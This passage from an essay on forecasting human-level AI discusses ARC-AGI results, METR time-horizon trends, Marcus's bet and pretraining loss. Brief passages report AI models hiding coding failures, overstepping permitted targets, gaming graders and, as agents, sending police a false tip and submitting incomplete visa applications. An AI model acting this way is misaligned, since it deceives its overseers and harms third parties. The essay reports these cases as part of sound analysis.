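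Current models easily answer the frisbee questions and similar questions about almost any other photograph. Brooks was right that the neighbouring abilities need testing, but models now do well on many of those tests. A model that passes a calculus exam today can also explain its method, find the mistake in a student's answer and write a program to check the result. His forecast about the MIT degree looks badly wrong for the written courses, though the degree also requires laboratory work and, as he noted, a swimming test.

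AI systems still combine abilities differently from people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Few people are so good at the first and so bad at the second. Failure on one task can also mislead people about general ability. Language models that could write working programs used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", and some critics wrongly took this as proof that the models were stupid in general.

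The word "learn" is less misleading now that a language model can pick up a new task during a conversation without an engineer's help. Whether "understand" is misleading is harder to settle. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) summarises an argument by the researcher Valerio Capraro that the same answer can come from completely different processes, so matching people's answers does not establish general intelligence. A difference in process matters for a forecast only if it leads to different behaviour, which is most likely on unfamiliar problems.

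### The first-step fallacy and Mitchell's list

Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuous path to human-level AI. He quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The comparison works well for Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but poorly for language models. As developers trained larger models for longer, the same systems improved at translation, programming, law exams and mathematics, so a gain in one subject was fairly good evidence of gains in others. This suggests that such training does lead toward general ability, though it doesn't show how far the improvement can continue.

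In her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell included Dreyfus's point in a list of four fallacies. Another is that tasks that are hard for people must be hard for machines, and that easy ones must be easy. Researchers called Go one of the most challenging games for AI, yet Mitchell repeats Gary Marcus's observation that charades, which children play, would be much harder for a machine. AI is also better at mathematics than at physical tasks that require dexterity, which supports her warning.

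Mitchell also warns against "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 term for names that credit a program with more than it does. When researchers call a benchmark a test of "reading comprehension" and a program outscores people on it, newspapers report that computers read better than people. The warning is still useful, since one of the best-known current benchmarks has "AGI" in its name.

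The remaining fallacy she describes is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She thinks human thought may depend on having a body, emotions and a social life. This objection to forecasts about mathematics or programming is weaker than it was in 2021, because models without bodies now do so much mental work well. It could still be right about physical work, or about jobs that depend on long relationships with other people.

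### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. On this measure, someone who plays a new card game well after two rounds is more intelligent than a program that plays it perfectly after ten million rounds.

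Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every area enclosed by green cells turns yellow. The puzzles require no language and only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers should not help.

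According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a contest based on the puzzles, two people who tried the private test set scored 97% and 98%. Machines did far worse for years. The winning program in a 2020 contest scored about 20% by trying enormous numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered immediately also did badly, even as they grew larger. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. The best contest entry reached 53.5% in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored about 88% on a similar set.

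The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the originals, but each was solved by at least two members of the public. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later, and the best reached 91.25%.

These contest results illustrate performance without competence. The 2025 winner was a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles, and nobody would expect it to do unrelated tasks such as drafting a contract. A high score therefore does not show general ability in a system built for the test, even though Chollet designed the test to avoid this problem.

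General-purpose models may have had similar practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmark, reports some evidence of this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which number stood for which colour. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in the benchmark. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle would closely resemble one from training.

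### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Without instructions, the player has to work out the controls and the aim by experimenting, then use what they learned on the easy early levels to complete the later ones. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less.

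Scores depend on how many actions a player needs, and later levels count for more. If a typical person who completes a level takes *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above human performance. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The score falls to 4% at five times as many actions, when the organisers stop the attempt.

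The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 was released, while people could supposedly solve 100% of the games. If each game had five levels, a model that completed only the first level of every game, using five times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.3%. The models had therefore made a little progress, but almost none beyond the introductory levels. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in lowering the human standard, but its estimate is a fairer comparison than 100%.

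OpenAI complained mainly about the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, stores its record of the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out much of the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

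According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons between companies fair. The foundation also had evidence that a tailored harness can give a false impression. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game that it otherwise failed completely, but it scored zero on another game with or without the harness. However, that harness contained strategies for playing, whereas OpenAI's settings contained no hints and were already part of its products. OpenAI's settings therefore give a better idea of what a customer's system can do, while the standard set-up shows whether a model can decide for itself which notes to keep.

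In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's system, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even with its extended reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%, although the two figures came from different set-ups. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in a few months, which is still remarkable. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one.

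GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra recorded the rules and its plans in a compact notation it made up as it played.

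Winning with few moves is only part of what Chollet set out to measure. The score does not account for cost, or for how much text and how many similar games the model met in training. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game. The price will probably fall, but people also need far less total experience than the model, and the benchmark cannot measure that difference.

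OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called the model's results on unfamiliar games a major milestone but did not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. The results still undermine one sceptical argument, that AI can only repeat patterns from its training and fails at anything new, because GPT-6 Astra learned the games within a single session. The ability to do this is a large part of what people had said AI lacked.

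### What the mathematics results add

The proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence than any benchmark in one respect, because the answers could not have been in the training data. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, had no known solution until an AI system solved it. The results also cover a wide range of mathematics. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and GPT-6 Astra helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Current models have something much closer to competence in mathematics as a whole than Slagle's calculus program, which was good at one kind of exercise.

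The implications for other subjects are less clear. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate a field when they already have enough knowledge of it and the field provides an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both conditions almost perfectly. A developer can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times, check each proof by computer and train on the successes. Nobody can do this with a school's plan for improving attendance, whose results take years to appear and have many causes.

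AI may already depend less on prior knowledge. In spring 2026 the foundation wrote that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on knowledge of the subject, but within months GPT-6 Astra had mastered games designed to require almost none. The need for checkable answers seems more likely to last, since the games also show the player when a level is complete.

Williams thinks responsible sceptics should stop calling current systems "fancy auto-complete" or denying abilities the systems plainly have. It is more reasonable to doubt whether the same methods will work as well where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

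### The abilities said to be missing

Current models are weak at learning from experience after training. This can matter a lot. In the dispute over the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled when it could keep its own earlier reasoning. Good notes were enough for GPT-6 Astra to master a game in one sitting, but an employee has far more to learn. Over two years, a nurse or an accountant absorbs thousands of small lessons about particular colleagues, patients and clients, and could not write many of those lessons down. None of the ARC-AGI tests measures this kind of learning, and success at short games is weak evidence that a model can do it.

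Another common complaint is that AI systems are unreliable. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro) argues that general intelligence requires dependable results outside selected benchmarks, and that recent claims of AGI quietly drop this requirement. Small error rates add up over long tasks. For example, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. A system that checks its work can do far better, so an AI that conceals its failures is a particular problem. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra twice as likely to hide failures in coding, but does not make clear what OpenAI compared it with.

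Agents also do things that nobody wanted. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October report in which Anthropic described Claude submitting incomplete visa applications on a real government website and sending the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Developers can reduce particular failures quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and its successor in none. The result is encouraging, but the test covers one kind of failure in conditions that OpenAI chose.

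Factual accuracy has improved as models have learned to search for sources, but errors can still ruin otherwise good work. A researcher at Epoch AI asked Claude Code to reproduce an interactive website for a complex economic model. The site worked but had so many factual errors and missing parts that the researcher could not use it. The researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would succeed on its first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. One person's task cannot show how common such failures are, and newer models may already do better.

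Judgement on open-ended work is the hardest ability to test, because a test needs an agreed answer. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user intended, and that it often takes on more than the user asked for. He also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the model scored only 37.6% on a measure of proper conduct in workplace tasks. That was still four times as high as any earlier model's score, partly because it asked permission before acting. Both observations can be true, because asking permission and understanding what someone wants are different skills.

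In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*).

The survey came before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before the large gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, so it does not show what the same researchers think now. Those results would probably have surprised many of them, but they do not prove the majority wrong, because it is hard to say how much of the progress came from scale and how much from better ways of training models to reason. The majority could also be right even if human-level AI arrives by 2030. If it needs one more invention, such as a good way for models to retain what they learn, and someone makes that invention next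 year, scaling alone would not have been enough, but the early forecasts would still be correct.

### Gary Marcus's ten tasks

Marcus has made his objections testable by betting on them. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out his bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI could do ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

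A panel of judges will decide which tasks are technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. Ten entirely separate systems would not qualify, but some tailoring is allowed. Several tasks come from an earlier challenge to Elon Musk that Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe. The bet leaves out physical work, including that challenge's task of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

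Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The judges have not ruled, so the assessments here are estimates.

| Task | Likely position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | Uncertain; the humour is hard to test |
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters | Probably met |
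| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Uncertain; accuracy is the main obstacle |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partly met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Probably feasible if software checks every citation |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Not shown |
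| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | Not met |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| Make Nobel-quality, paradigm-shifting discoveries with little or no human help | Disputed |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

The task on formalising proofs poses the clearest problem for Marcus's statement. Mathematicians leave out steps that they expect readers to supply, as Brooks also observes, so a translator has to understand the argument well enough to fill the gaps. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that an AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or can be reached with little extra reading.

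News of the computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof came five days after Marcus's post. The AI had to find that argument as well as express it formally, whereas Marcus's task supplies the argument. In November, independent checkers verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days of its announcement. A perfect score on 20 varied papers would still require high reliability, but the autumn's results make it hard to call the task infeasible.

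AI has also come close on video games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The ARC-AGI-3 results are direct evidence that models can solve original puzzles in unfamiliar games. But "almost any" is a high standard, because it includes fast action games and games that take a person dozens of hours.

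The coding task is harder than it looks because the bet requires a large program with no mistakes. A Millennium Prize proof is comparable in importance to work that wins a Nobel Prize, but discoveries are disputed because an answer to a famous question need not change how scientists think about a subject, and because a mathematician took part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

Marcus may well win. On Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 83% in a January 2025 snapshot, before any of these results. Because Brundage needs eight successes, he loses if AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, even if it does everything else on the list. Almost every working adult would fail at all three. If Marcus won for that reason, it would show that AI had not matched the most gifted people at original work. Matching them is a much higher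 standard than doing most people's jobs about as well as they do.

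## Extending capability trends into the future

Even if AI's test results reflect broad ability, forecasters still have to estimate how fast that ability will grow. Many do this by extending a trend, most often the trend in METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, calls the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Converting such a trend into a date takes only simple arithmetic, but small changes in the inputs can move the date by years.

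### How METR measures the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes expressing AI's ability as the time humans need for the tasks it can complete, because a percentage score gives little idea of what a system can do. METR's 2025 announcement of the same title adds that agents often have the skill for each step of a job but struggle to put many steps together.

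METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Staff also check for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating.

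METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which we can write as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and *P* is the chance that the AI completes it. *k* describes how sharply *P* falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which *P* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *P* is 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points would put the 90% horizon at about nine minutes and the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

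On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% figure does not mean that it had an even chance on every two-hour task. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

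METR finds the doubling time by plotting the leading models' horizons against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fitting a straight line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth appears faster over the shorter periods, either because progress has sped up or because a few recent models have more influence on the line.

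In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months and reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI is weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

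### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time needed to get from a starting length to a target length is

months = *D* × log₂(target ÷ start)

Suppose that AI starts with a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR thought its January tasks could measure reliably, and that the target is 2,000 hours, about one working year. The target is about seven doublings away, which would take about 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 49 months if it doubles every seven. If the best model had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, when METR added its warning about longer measurements, AI would reach the target in September 2028 at the faster rate or June 2030 at the slower rate.

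| Start | Target | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 5.3 hours at 50% | 2,000 hours | 8.6 | 34 | 60 |
| 66 hours at 50% | 2,000 hours | 4.9 | 20 | 34 |
| 3 hours at 80% | 2,000 hours | 9.4 | 38 | 66 |
| 16 hours at 50% | 167 hours (one month's work) | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 16 hours at 50% | 20,000 hours (ten years' work) | 10.3 | 41 | 72 |

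The starting points of 5.3 and 66 hours are the ends of METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the central estimate as about 12 hours and says she does not take the number literally. The uncertainty about this one model shifts the projected date by 14 months at the faster doubling time and by more than two years at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability adds another 10 to 17 months, starting from the three-hour level that AI reached in April.

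The threshold for human-level AI is the hardest input to justify, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to it. A year's work at most jobs consists of many shorter pieces. METR similarly says of its own tasks that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An AI with a horizon of a month might therefore be able to do most of what an office worker does in a year. But success half the time would be unacceptable in many of those jobs, and the horizon measures how well a newcomer does, without the knowledge a worker picks up over the year.

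The doubling time may not stay constant either. If each doubling takes four months for one more year and seven months after that, the seven doublings take 40 months. Doublings could also get faster, especially if AI contributes more to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that it already does at one company.

### Few long tasks, and tidy ones

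METR has the least data on long tasks, which matter most for forecasts. The January set contains 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Changing the tasks also changed the results for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

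The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move a forecast by about five months if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which could also change the doubling time.

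Equal proportional increases in time horizon also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the two-to-30-minute range between 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. Some of the apparent speed of progress in those years was probably due to the scale. But the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 over the following year, doubling every three to four months, and the similar difficulty of shorter tasks cannot explain that growth.

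Another objection is that most of the tasks involve software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A trend in software therefore supports forecasts of the automated coder much better than forecasts of AI that can do every office job.

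The tasks are also tidier than real work: each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. For these reasons, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job. Results from actual workplaces support the warning. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

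Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure how much time horizons estimated from benchmarks differ from those in actual use, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend.

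One weakness of this comparison is that Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, because METR had not measured them directly. Another, which Naam addresses, is that some real requests are impossible or too vague to complete. If these make up more than a fifth of requests, even a perfect system cannot reach 80% success. Still, a constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings and would delay a forecast by 20 to 35 months. A widening gap would be more serious, because the true doubling time for real work would be longer than METR's.

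### Why equal steps on a test are not equal steps in ability

Most other capability trends use percentage scores, which are even harder to extrapolate. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts them with temperature. Each additional degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat, but no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of extra ability.

A model that improves from 50% to 59% on a test gains nine points, as does one that improves from 90% to 99%. But the first now makes 18% fewer mistakes, while the second makes 90% fewer, which matters far more to anyone who wants to use the model without checking its answers. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so progress on every test must eventually appear to slow, even if the models keep improving at the same rate.

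The shape of the graph also depends on how difficult the test's questions are. Suppose a test has 50 school problems and 50 research problems, with nothing in between, and a model's mathematical ability grows steadily. Its score will climb to 50%, stay there for a long time, then climb to 100%. Someone looking only at the scores would see a breakthrough, a plateau and another breakthrough.

Statisticians can partly correct for this by working with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On that scale, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are roughly equal steps apart, although the gains in points are 23, 15 and seven. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, uses related methods to place models and tests on a common scale. But the equal steps come from the assumptions of the statistical model. Lewis likens this to IQ, where nobody can say that a rise from 85 to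 100 is the same improvement as one from 115 to 130.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of AI capabilities and found that progress on three sped up around the time companies began training models to reason at length. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, rose in a straight line. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. Speedups on three of four measures are fairly good evidence of acceleration, but the measures are not independent. Researchers design new tests around what current models can almost do, and Lewis points out that this could produce the same false acceleration in several measures at once.

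### How exponential trends end

Brooks argued in 2017 that many people suffer from "exponentialism", the habit of assuming that exponential growth will continue. He said this assumption can fail because growth reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or the process was never exponential.

Brooks's example of saturated demand is the iPod, Apple's music player. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPod on sale in 2017 had 128. Growth stopped because by 2007 an iPod could hold any reasonable person's entire music collection, so few people would pay for more, and not because engineers had reached a physical limit.

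Brooks's other example, Moore's law, lasted about 50 years. Gordon Moore had only four data points in 1965 when he predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. The doubling time gradually grew to more than two years, and the trend began to fail when components became so small that quantum effects interfered. The iPod trend fitted its five data points perfectly, yet it collapsed almost at once. A close fit to past data is therefore a poor guide to how long a trend will last. METR has the same difficulty with its own data. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off.

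For AI, the most obvious physical limit is computing power. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the recent growth in training computation to continue until 2026, when individual companies would complete data-centre campuses that each use a gigawatt of electricity. That is about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Another tenfold increase in computation would require much more efficient chips or ten times as much hardware, which would need more electricity, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

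Some of the recent growth may also come from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training on text in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. A company that raises this stage from 1% to 50% of its computing budget gets 50 times as much of it without buying more chips, but cannot do so again. *METR Time Horizons* makes this argument about the growth since 2024, which it puts at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, if the extra growth stops soon, it will have brought the older trend forward by less than a year.

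A shortage of computing power might slow progress less than these arguments suggest, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. But nobody can plan when such breakthroughs will happen, so the possibility widens the range of plausible dates more than it supports any particular one.

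Data could run short too. AI companies have increased the amount of text they train on much faster than people produce new text. Training models on problems with checkable answers partly makes up for the shortage in mathematics and programming, but this becomes harder as tasks get longer. A developer can run a ten-minute task millions of times and train on every result, but a task that takes a person a year gives far fewer results, even if AI works several times faster.

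Money limits both computing power and data. A training run that costs $1 billion and triples in price each year would cost $243 billion after five years, more than almost any company could pay unless its revenue grew nearly as fast. Rising costs of using the models could also make the trend misleading, if AI completed longer tasks only at a higher cost than paying a person to do them. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that higher spending per task does not explain most of the recent gains. A commenter there suggests checking whether the cost of running AI on METR's tasks is doubling faster than the time horizon.

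Demand for AI is unlikely to stop growing as suddenly as demand for iPod storage did, because AI that could do most office work would compete for a large part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. Demand for particular uses can still level off. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals gains little from its ability to prove theorems, so AI companies can keep financing larger models only if customers will pay for harder work.

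Brooks placed AI under his remaining heading, growth that was never exponential. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and said that no law determined how often such events would happen. METR's later data count against this view, because an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But a series of separate inventions can look like a smooth curve, especially if researchers find a new one about as often as an old one stops yielding gains. Moore's law also depended on a long series of inventions. The regular growth since 2019 is a good reason to expect a few more doublings, but a much weaker reason to expect the ten or so that the most demanding targets in the table require.

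### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that does not depend on any set of test questions. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or piece of a word that came next. If the model always gives the right piece a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same information in another form. In this example it is 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely answers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that better prediction is the main source of AI's abilities and that most other techniques only make use of it.

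Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, which is a fall of roughly 2% a year in perplexity itself. From February 2026 the logarithm fell seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, or roughly 14% in perplexity. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining has not reached its limit.

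*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives several reasons for caution. The sample of code is small, and the graph may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into pieces. Toby Ord also worries that the graph's shape could be a product of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Anyone extending the loss trend during those years would have missed most of the improvement in capability.

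Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The omission matters as much for forecasting as it does for the proposal he mainly criticizes, which would base limits on AI development on loss. He argues that companies could respond to such limits by relying more on reinforcement learning or by using the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

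The sudden fall in loss has not produced an equally sudden rise in general measures of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text while working on a problem, so better prediction need not lead to a matching improvement in finished work. METR says the note had less review than its usual research.

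A backlog of research at OpenAI could also explain why the loss fell. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the March 2026 release as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power it had already built up. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, and the steep decline since February would be a poor basis for predicting 2028. If the loss keeps falling at the present rate through 2027, a backlog will no longer be a convincing explanation.

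## Whether AI will speed up its own development

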